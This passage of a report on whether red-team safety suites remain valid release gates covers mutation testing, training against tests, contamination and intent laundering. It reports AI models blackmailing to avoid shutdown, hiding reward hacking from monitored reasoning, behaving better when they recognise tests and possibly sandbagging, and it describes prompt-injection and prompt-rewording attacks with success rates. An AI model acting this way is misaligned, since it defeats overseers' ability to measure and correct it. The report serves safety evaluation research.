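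The judge needs checking too, since a suite misses any harmful reply that its judge accepts. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) introduced errors into acceptable software design diagrams and counted how many a language model judge noticed. People still had to look for false alarms, which this method cannot measure.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model passes the 500-prompt gate with three failures, against a limit of five. Its developer builds 24 defective variants, each with one safeguard removed or weakened. Testers who know each defect then try to trigger it. They get 20 of the variants to give harmful replies that the original model refuses to give. They find no difference between the other four and the original, so the developer sets those four aside as equivalent to it.

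The developer runs the suite on the remaining 20. Seventeen fail the gate and three pass, so the mutation score is 17/20, or 0.85. Of the three that pass, one complies with encoded requests, one stops refusing after ten turns of conversation, and one has no filter for Swahili. All 500 prompts are single messages in plain English, so the suite could not have revealed any of these defects, and the developer now knows what kinds of prompt to add.

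The score depends on what counts as detection. If a variant fails five prompts instead of three, its ASR rises from 0.6% to 1% and it still passes the gate. An engineer looking for changes would count it as detected, but anyone judging the gate should count it as a survivor. False alarms also matter, because a gate that rejected every model would score a perfect 1.0. Results also vary between runs, so the developer should run the unaltered model several times to confirm that it keeps passing.

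The developer chose the 20 defects rather than sampling them at random from all possible defects, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the score, about 0.62 to 0.97, does not apply. Adding ten variants with weaknesses to harmful images would lower the score of an unchanged text-only suite to 17/30, or 0.57, because the suite would detect none of them. A score of 0.85 therefore means that the suite detects 85% of the defects on one list, not that the model is 85% safe or that the suite will detect 85% of the defects that arise in training.

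Tuning can also lower the score. If the developer trains the model on these 500 prompts until it memorises the refusals, a variant that has lost its more general caution may still refuse all 500. The suite would then miss a defect it used to detect, so a score from one release may not hold for the next.

### Partial attempts

No published study appears to have computed a mutation score for a fixed red-team suite used as a release gate. The method is still a proposal, though several groups have tried parts of it.

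The study closest in procedure deals with permissions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) seeded 1,084 faults in ten systems where several language-model agents divide up a task. For example, an agent that answers general questions for an airline could gain the power to change a passenger's seat. They built three test suites to imitate common ways of testing agents. The suites detected 40% to 56% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool, and 19% to 28% of the faults that only deleted a restriction. Ordinary tests contain requests for permitted actions, so a missing restriction rarely affects the result. A red-team suite should do better because it contains requests for forbidden actions, but it covers only the ones its writers thought of.

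A fourth suite, with a probe for every restriction, detected every fault. It was bound to, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only faults that at least one of its tests could detect. The four variants set aside in the worked example raise the same problem, because they may be harmless or the testers may have failed to find an attack that works.

A test suite can also score highly while the software it tests still has many failures. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, had a language model rewrite an agent's instructions until the agent passed a set of visible tests. A separate agent running the same model then wrote faulty versions, such as one that skips an identity check. When Rehan changed the agents' requirements and repeated the process, the visible tests detected every faulty version in every successful run, yet the finished agents passed an average of only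 78% of a hidden set of tests. The faulty versions were based on a list of only five to seven kinds of fault per agent, so a perfect score was fairly easy to reach.

Other groups have put defects into models to check their methods of detecting bad behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a tool that writes test scenarios for any behaviour a researcher names. They used hidden instructions to give ten copies of Claude models an odd trait each, then compared them with unaltered copies. The tests separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the unaltered model promoted itself as often as the one instructed to, which makes the altered copy an equivalent mutant. A mutation tester would exclude it and report nine out of nine. However, Bloom wrote each set of scenarios for the trait being tested, while a fixed suite has to detect defects its authors may not have anticipated.

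That is much harder. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an automated investigator had to identify which of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, each model had. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. Unlike a fixed suite, the investigator could choose each question based on the previous answer.

Developers can already make defective models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends using deliberately misaligned models to check that a company's monitoring detects them, and reports that Anthropic does this. Running a stored suite on the same models would take little extra work.

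### Do seeded defects resemble natural ones?

A suite could detect every seeded defect and still miss those that training produces. In ordinary software, the competent-programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct code with small mistakes, gives some reason to expect seeded defects to resemble real ones, and Just and colleagues found that they mostly do. The hypothesis has no obvious counterpart for language models, because their behaviour is learned rather than written line by line, and a flaw in training may affect many behaviours at once. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for coupling comes from traditional software, and argues that altering a neural network in isolation is not enough to test the whole driving system around it.

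How researchers introduce a defect also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the best tool identified the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and hardly at all when the model had also been trained more strongly against confessing. A suite's score on the same list of behaviours could therefore be high or low depending on the training method, and a developer who wanted a high score could choose the method that makes the behaviours easier to find.

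Seeding can also cause unintended damage to a model. In *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note, a team at Arcadia Alignment found that models with deliberate flaws often followed instructions less well than the originals. Some of AuditBench's smaller models mentioned invented names from their training data in 15% of their responses, often for no reason. A suite might flag such a model because of this damage without detecting the intended defect. In the replies, one of AuditBench's makers attributed part of the damage to how they had trained the smaller models and said their main results came from a larger one. Another reader thought most of the evidence for serious damage was weak.

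Concealment is harder to deal with. In 2025, Anthropic released a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that rates its answers and to hide that it does so. Automated red teaming failed to expose that objective. The coupling hypothesis is little help here, because a suite that detects a hundred simple defects may still miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

Developers could test this objection the way Just and colleagues did. They already have natural defects in old checkpoints that failed in known ways and in versions they withdrew after an incident. They could score many different suites on the seeded defects and see whether the high scorers also detect more of the natural ones. Until someone does this, a low mutation score is more informative than a high one, because a suite that misses an obvious seeded defect has a real gap, while a suite that detects them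 all may only be good at detecting that kind.

### Testing a model against its own documentation

In the closest published work, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) treated the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and test results. The researchers found 56 safety claims in the sections on self-harm, violence and bias, 29 of which could be tested with prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings or tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

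They then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand which claims each prompt could test. Only 17 of the 29 claims had at least one suitable prompt. Checking whether each claim has a suitable prompt is a coverage criterion for test adequacy. It is stricter than checking coverage of a list of hazards, because a prompt about violence does not necessarily test a particular claim about violence.

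Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 prompts. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 altered versions by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing or changing the targeted social group. A panel of three judge models found 312 cases where a model had refused the original but complied with the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them. In about half of the 312, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model had not really complied. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that a refusal test could check.

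Moshood and colleagues altered the prompts, so the second half of their study tests the models and does not produce a mutation score for SORRY-Bench. In 94 of the 135 cases where the altered request was still harmful or might have been, reviewers decided that the model had not complied. With a judge that unreliable, anyone who computed a mutation score could credit a suite with detecting a defect when the variant's replies were harmless.

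The two methods would work well together. For each of the 17 claims with a suitable prompt, a developer could build a model variant that violates the claim and check whether the suite detects it. The other 12 claims need new prompts first, because a model could violate any of them and still pass the suite.

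## Experiments that train models against tests

Experiments can show developers how far a repair extends beyond the prompts that led to it, which the statistics of test reuse and software-testing theory cannot. Researchers train a model on known data and measure it twice, once on a test that resembles the data and once on something the training did not cover. If the model improves only on the first, that suggests it was fitted to the test.

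### Training on look-alikes of a test

In 2025 Anthropic placed leading AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude models not to do this. It tested them with honeypots, staged situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of runs on average. Its initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included them.

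Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similarly structured honeypots, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. Next they generated responses with an extra instruction, such as to respect rules and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant explained its ethical reasons more often in these transcripts, and this time the rate fell to about 3%.

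Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It contained no honeypots, but training on it worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with about 1/28 as many tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate on the three honeypots |
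|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on the honeypots alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. The researchers therefore consider direct training on a test risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect but not much rarer.

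The same thing seems to have happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker than the controlled one because the two models differ in many other ways.

Even the controlled comparison changes two things. The advice dataset is less like the test, but its answers are also better, because Claude rewrote each one with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the honeypot rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training, so distance from the test cannot be the whole explanation. A set of honeypots with equally careful answers might have done better on the audit.

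Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypot scores to choose among many versions of their datasets, so the scores of the best versions partly reflect luck. The audit may have the same weakness, to a lesser degree.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on material that looked nothing like the test, combining machine-written documents about the constitution with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

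They also found a simple reason for the original failures. Nearly all of Anthropic's earlier safety training was chat, whereas the honeypots gave the model tools and let it act. When they added tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions to ordinary chat training, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the task and the users' requests stayed the same. A suite of only chat prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

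A model's good behaviour can depend on small details. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised from that fine-tuning to different values. So even a developer who knows exactly which examples a model learned from may be unable to predict how it behaves elsewhere.

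Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules). They object to training on honeypots because those scenarios represent a much broader failure. A red-team suite normally represents broader failures too, since a developer would otherwise have little reason to use it as a release gate.

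### More attacks, but only two templates

A developer could respond by adding many more attacks to the training data. In a pilot experiment, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this helps less if the attacks are all alike (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

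Their model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose training data already contained attacks written from fixed templates. They added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attack model trained with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for each attempt in which the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's, and 0 otherwise. Once it finds a wording that works, training makes similar wordings more likely and offers little added reward for exploring others. Its attacks clustered around two templates.

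After training, Qwen3-4B was better at resisting attacks like those in its training data. But the attack success rate for a family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

That rise could be due to chance. The test set has 420 attacked cases, and even if all of them came from this one family and the two measurements were independent, chance alone would produce a five-point gap about one time in nine. The average ASR across all the unseen fixed attacks also fell. The result is therefore better evidence that training on two templates gave no protection against this family than that it made the model more vulnerable.

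| Training of Qwen3-4B | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | ASR, attacks found by automated search | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Attack examples | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Attack examples with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The last column matters because an agent that gets worse at tasks in general will also complete fewer of an attacker's tasks. Training on attack examples reduced success on ordinary tasks by about a fifth, while the attack success rate on unseen fixed attacks fell by about two fifths. Lost ability may explain some of the drop in attack success, but probably not all of it.

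The third model also learned to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request. This check does not depend on recognising any particular wording, because an attacker who rewords an injection still cannot change what the user asked for. The model's much lower ASR on unseen attacks fits what Kutasov and colleagues found with honeypots, where training on reasons worked better than training on good conduct alone. However, the search results rest on only 40 cases, in which 23 attacks succeeded without training, 16 after training on examples, and 11 after training that included reasoning.

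### Covering skills instead of attacks

If variety matters, a developer needs a way to measure it. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2025) proposed counting the tricks that prompts use, which they call adversarial skills. Counting distinct prompts doesn't work, because two prompts can share no words and still use the same trick. They collected jailbreaks from 32 papers, used language models to describe the skills in each jailbreak, and then looked for a small set of basic skills that could account for the rest.

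The method is called dictionary learning, and He and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection. A language model writes a short explanation of how each attack works, and a second program turns the explanation into a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar explanations get similar vectors. If X holds the vectors, the algorithm looks for a dictionary V of basic skills and a set of weights A that minimise

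½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁.

The first term is small when combinations of the basic skills reproduce the attacks closely. The second is small when each attack needs only a few skills, and α sets the balance between the two. For a new attack, the program finds the skills that best reproduce it, and a language model rates how well the descriptions of those skills explain what the attack does.

Dabas and colleagues found that most later jailbreaks recombined skills from earlier ones, and that a dictionary of these skills explained unseen attacks better as it covered more skills. They then trained models on varied combinations of skills, which made the models more resistant to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Covering more skills helped more than adding more examples.

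If that holds generally, a suite built around skills should stay useful longer than one built around famous attacks. But both the descriptions and the verdicts come from language models, and vague dictionary entries such as "misleads the model about context" could apply to almost anything. The training result is better evidence, because a vague dictionary would be a poor source of training examples. However, that result cannot show how a model will handle a skill that nobody has used yet.

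He and colleagues tested the idea by giving RL-Hammer an extra reward for attacks that the current dictionary explained poorly. They divided each run into five phases, trained a new defender on each phase's attacks, and tested it on a family of attacks held out from that phase. Without the extra reward, the attacks became more alike, and the held-out ASR rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With it, the attacks became more varied, and the held-out ASR fell from 50% to 20%.

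The direction of both changes supports the theory, but the second run began with a much worse defender and so had far more room to improve. The two runs ended only five points apart. The complete method from He and colleagues, which combines varied attacks with training in reasoning, did much better, keeping the ASR below 10% for each of six adaptive attack methods.

### A model trained against its own attacker

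OpenAI has reported larger gains from a similar approach at far greater scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built only to attack other models. OpenAI gave it about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into a product. GPT‑Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models train at the same time.

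1. Each practice environment specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response, and revises the attack.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes its original task.
4. Both sides learn from the result, so old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find others.

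Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. Less capable versions of it had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals could.

One early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured success on held-out environments, so the model had not just memorised the right response to particular emails or web pages. OpenAI also checked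 that the model had kept its general abilities and not begun to refuse legitimate requests.

This is the best evidence so far that training on attacks can produce more than narrow repairs. The improvement carried over to new environments without making the model less useful, whereas Qwen3-4B's improvement came with some loss of usefulness. A developer with an attacker this productive also doesn't need to train on one fixed list of prompts.

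OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in new environments, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had already learned from. GPT-Red could revise an attack after seeing a response, but it finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's training never required it to find.

OpenAI does offer a reason to expect wider protection: GPT-Red is much stronger than human attackers. In a copy of a published prompt-injection contest, with environments unlike those it had trained on, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. A model that withstands the stronger attacker should usually withstand the weaker one too, but this depends on whether the two succeed in the same ways. OpenAI doesn't report how much their successes overlapped, and some of the humans' successes may have come from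 methods GPT-Red rarely uses.

GPT-Red can transfer its skills to new targets. It developed attacks on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the machine to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. These results show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but not how GPT-5.6 would fare against a different one. OpenAI's account includes no results for outside attackers against GPT-5.6.

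On a separate benchmark, OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. That gain is large but much smaller than the fall in GPT-Red's success rate to one in 2,000 attempts, so some of the resistance may be specific to GPT-Red. The comparison is rough, because the earlier model may already have benefited from training against GPT-Red's predecessors, and OpenAI does not explain how it built the benchmark.

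The 0.05% is also a share of attempts, while the 84% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, so the two cannot be compared directly. If every scenario had the same 0.05% rate, an attacker with 60 independent tries would succeed in about 3% of scenarios. But the average would also be 0.05% if 99% of scenarios were impossible to break and attacks on the rest succeeded 5% of the time. In one of those weaker scenarios, an attacker would have a 95% chance of success in 60 tries. A release gate should therefore be based on results in the worst scenarios as well as the average.

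Robustness to one attacker probably extends further to others when that attacker's methods are more varied. RL-Hammer attacked a single target and converged on two templates. GPT-Red attacked many defenders that kept improving, which should have forced it to search more widely, but OpenAI has not published a measure of how varied GPT-Red's attacks became. The dictionary method would be one way to find out. Training a second attacker independently and comparing the two on the same model would be more direct.

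### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can also spoil a test by changing the evidence the test relies on. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for reward hacking, which means earning a high grade through a shortcut without doing the task properly. If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may take fewer of them, or it may only mention them less.

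Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

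The 61% fall is in a count of words, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. The count also falls when a model mentions a shortcut once instead of three times. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start and 126 in the same length of time at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%, and the number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

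A test that counted only the admitted shortcuts would then have shown a 10% drop in shortcuts, while the true number rose by 26%. The share of failures caught by the test, the same measure used earlier for judges, would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A developer who assumed that this share had stayed constant would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

In a similar Google run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, though one pair of small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

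### Recognising a test

Researchers face the same problem when they read a model's reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness. They can count how often the model writes that a situation looks staged, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The absence of such remarks is even harder to interpret if training has discouraged them.

Researchers can also measure awareness by asking the model directly. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. They scored each model by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored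 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

Those models are now well over a year old. The method also measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it considers during a task. Researchers can avoid relying on questions or remarks by examining the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They look for a pattern that differs between tests and real use, then check whether it appears in new cases. The pattern may track a feature that merely accompanies tests, such as an artificial writing style.

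Remarks in a model's reasoning at least show that it can become aware of testing without being asked about it. OpenAI has published extracts in which models on an impossible coding task wonder about hidden tests that might run after they submit their work. In another extract, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone could tell if it did, concludes that they could, and decides to obey. The thought of inspection appears to have affected that decision, but in most remarks about testing, the model doesn't explain how the thought affected what it did.

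OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this kind of attention to how a task is assessed "metagaming" and examines it separately in training and in evaluations. The distinction is useful because a model constantly practices graded tasks during reinforcement learning. The model could learn to think about graders there and carry the habit into safety tests, even if its developer never trained it on a safety suite.

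### Behaving differently because of it

Recognition alone does not invalidate a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate A when it thinks it is in a test and at rate B when it does not. Let s be the share of test episodes in which it thinks it is in a test, and t the same share in real use. Its measured rate is sA + (1 − s)B, and its rate in real use is tA + (1 − t)B. If A and B are the same in both settings, the test understates misbehaviour by

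(s − t) × (B − A).

The error is zero if the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, even if it is good at spotting tests. It is also zero if the model suspects a test as often in real use as it does during tests. A developer therefore needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test, and how much its rate of suspicion differs between tests and real use. Counting how often the model voices suspicion during tests gives only a rough estimate of s.

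*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Anthropic's original study of blackmail, suggests how large B − A can be. Claude Opus 4 was told to consider whether its situation was real or a test before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where its output described the situation as real and 6.5% of runs where its output described it as a test. At those rates, a model that recognised half its tests would blackmail in about 31% of them. An otherwise identical successor that recognised 80% would do so in about 16%. The measured rate would roughly halve, even though the successor behaved no better in situations it takes to be real.

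That calculation assumes that the model's belief caused the difference. But the model sorted the runs itself, and the ones it called tests may have differed in other ways. For instance, a clumsily written email could make a scenario look staged and blackmail look less likely to work. The same caution applies to the *SayDo* figures for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

To find the cause, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against deception, which reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a broad set of tests unlike the training data. The training also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers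 raised this awareness and more common when they lowered it. They could not determine how much of the fall to 0.4% came from greater awareness rather than from training that generalised.

Researchers can estimate how much a model's test results depend on its awareness of being tested by suppressing that awareness. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test" and subtract it while the model works, a technique known as steering. Checking that steering reveals how a model behaves in real use requires a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built one with a harmless defect by training it to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was in a test and to leave them out otherwise. Steering made the model behave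 as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

The steering direction also came from the model before its special training, so the method did not rely on knowing the defect. Writing type hints is a simple habit, though, and a model with a strong reason to behave well under test might be harder to steer. Steering can also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour, so a rise in misconduct under steering does not always mean that the model was behaving well only for the test.

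Anthropic applied the technique to a real product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported the results in the model's 2025 system card. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, the model's output included suspicions that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors, so test awareness seems to account for only part of its improvement.

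Kutasov and colleagues describe the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as having trained on synthetic honeypots. Every honeypot is a staged test, and a model that sees thousands of them could learn to recognise staged tests as well as how to behave in them. This would help explain near-perfect honeypot results alongside worse behaviour elsewhere. Neither document isolates the effect, which would require comparing steering results for models that differ only in whether they were trained on the honeypot data.

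If a model recognises that it is being tested, this can also distort measurements of its abilities. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google considers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance when assessing whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A low score is reassuring in such an assessment, so a model that recognised the test could pass by doing badly on purpose.

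## Comparisons of old test prompts with new ones

Outsiders cannot repeat a company's training runs with and without a test's prompts. They have only the finished model, so they can look for signs that it was trained on those prompts, or compare its scores on old prompts with its scores on new ones.

### Looking for traces of the test

The simplest check is to search the training data for strings that also occur in the test. Usually only the developer has the access to do this, and the search misses items that have the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and ran the standard filters on the ones they found. The best filter was the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, which searches for shared 50-character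 strings. It removed 6.5% of the duplicates of one coding test. All the filters together removed 11% for that test and under 1% for another.

Test writers can also add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every copy of a test. Developers can then remove any file containing the code from their training data, and a model that can recite the code has almost certainly trained on one of those files. A canary doesn't help with copies that omit it, such as prompts quoted in a paper's appendix.

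Testers can ask a model to recite the test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes doing this with 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had helped compile in 2024. GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using knowledge of the software's later release notes. An audit of 138 tasks that an older model often failed found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

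Red-team suites may allow a similar check, because some of their supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. A model that refuses one of these but answers equally harmless questions from outside the suite has probably been trained on the suite. But a model may have learned from an item even if it can't recite or recognise it.

Testers can use likelihood tests to check whether a model trained on a benchmark. A language model assigns a probability to any text, usually a higher one if it trained on that text. The difference for one item is tiny, so testers combine many items and compare them with similar text that the model cannot have seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three likelihood methods on 25 models and found that they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One method gave false alarms when the comparison text differed in style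 from the benchmark. Another needed far more text than a benchmark contains.

A clean result may therefore mean only that the detector was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for this. Let m be the number of test items and α the share of them that the model has seen. Let e be the gap between a detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. With a 5% false alarm rate, the smallest α that the detector will find 80% of the time is about

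α = 2.49 / (e√m).

For 500 prompts and an e of 0.5, that is 22%. If a developer had trained on 25 of the prompts, the detector would detect it only about one time in seven, and raising the detection rate to 80% would take nearly 10,000 prompts. These figures are rough because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. They also found paraphrased items harder to detect than exact copies.

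Later training can hide the signs that a model was trained on test questions without removing the gain in its scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on test questions with worked answers, then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on other questions. Most contamination detectors did worse afterwards, but the model still averaged 45.6% on six tests, against 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the test questions. Developers do much of their safety training at these late stages. As recently as October 2025, *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* found no existing benchmark for detecting contamination from reinforcement learning.

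### Measuring the effect on the score

Even a clear trace of contamination does not show how much the score changed. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore defines contamination by its effect, as a score that fails to carry over to similar tests. It uses three kinds of comparison. A model that does worse on rephrased items has memorised the original wording. If it does as well on those but worse on new items of the same kind, it has learned the content of the original items. If it does worse only on a different test of the same ability, it may have learned the style of the first test, or the second test may measure something slightly different.

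Comparing a model's raw scores on the old and new tests is misleading if the new test is harder. ConStat corrects for this by running about 20 reference models on both tests and fitting a curve that predicts a model's old score from its new one. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, so the curve predicts 37% on the old one. The model scores 72% on the old test, which is 35 points above the prediction. When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on test items, ConStat detected 98% of those models by comparison with new items, while the best earlier method detected 71%.

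The tests all measured capabilities, and this correction would be harder to apply to red-team suites. If nearly every model refuses nearly every old prompt, the curve is almost flat and another perfect score does not stand out. If the reference models have all trained on the same public prompts, their inflated scores shape the curve and look normal against it.

Contamination is also more dangerous in a safety test than in a mathematics test, where it makes a model look better at mathematics than it is. A model that has learned a red-team suite's prompts looks safer than it is and passes the release gate. By contrast, a model that has seen the answers to a test for dangerous abilities looks more dangerous than it is, so its developer is likely to be more careful.

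### Taking out the alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote well-known test prompts to express the same harmful aim differently. The prompts came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 blunt harmful requests, and HarmBench, which covers a wider range. Both contain many phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker has reason to avoid. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set, and 207 remained after Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates. They used 200 prompts from HarmBench.

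GPT-5.1 rewrote each prompt by replacing alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moving real people, institutions and situations into an invented setting, such as a game world. It was supposed to keep every detail that mattered to the harmful aim. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies, and counted a reply to a rewritten prompt as a success only if it was unsafe and its details would work in the real world. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of prompts that succeeded, with one attempt at each.

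| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

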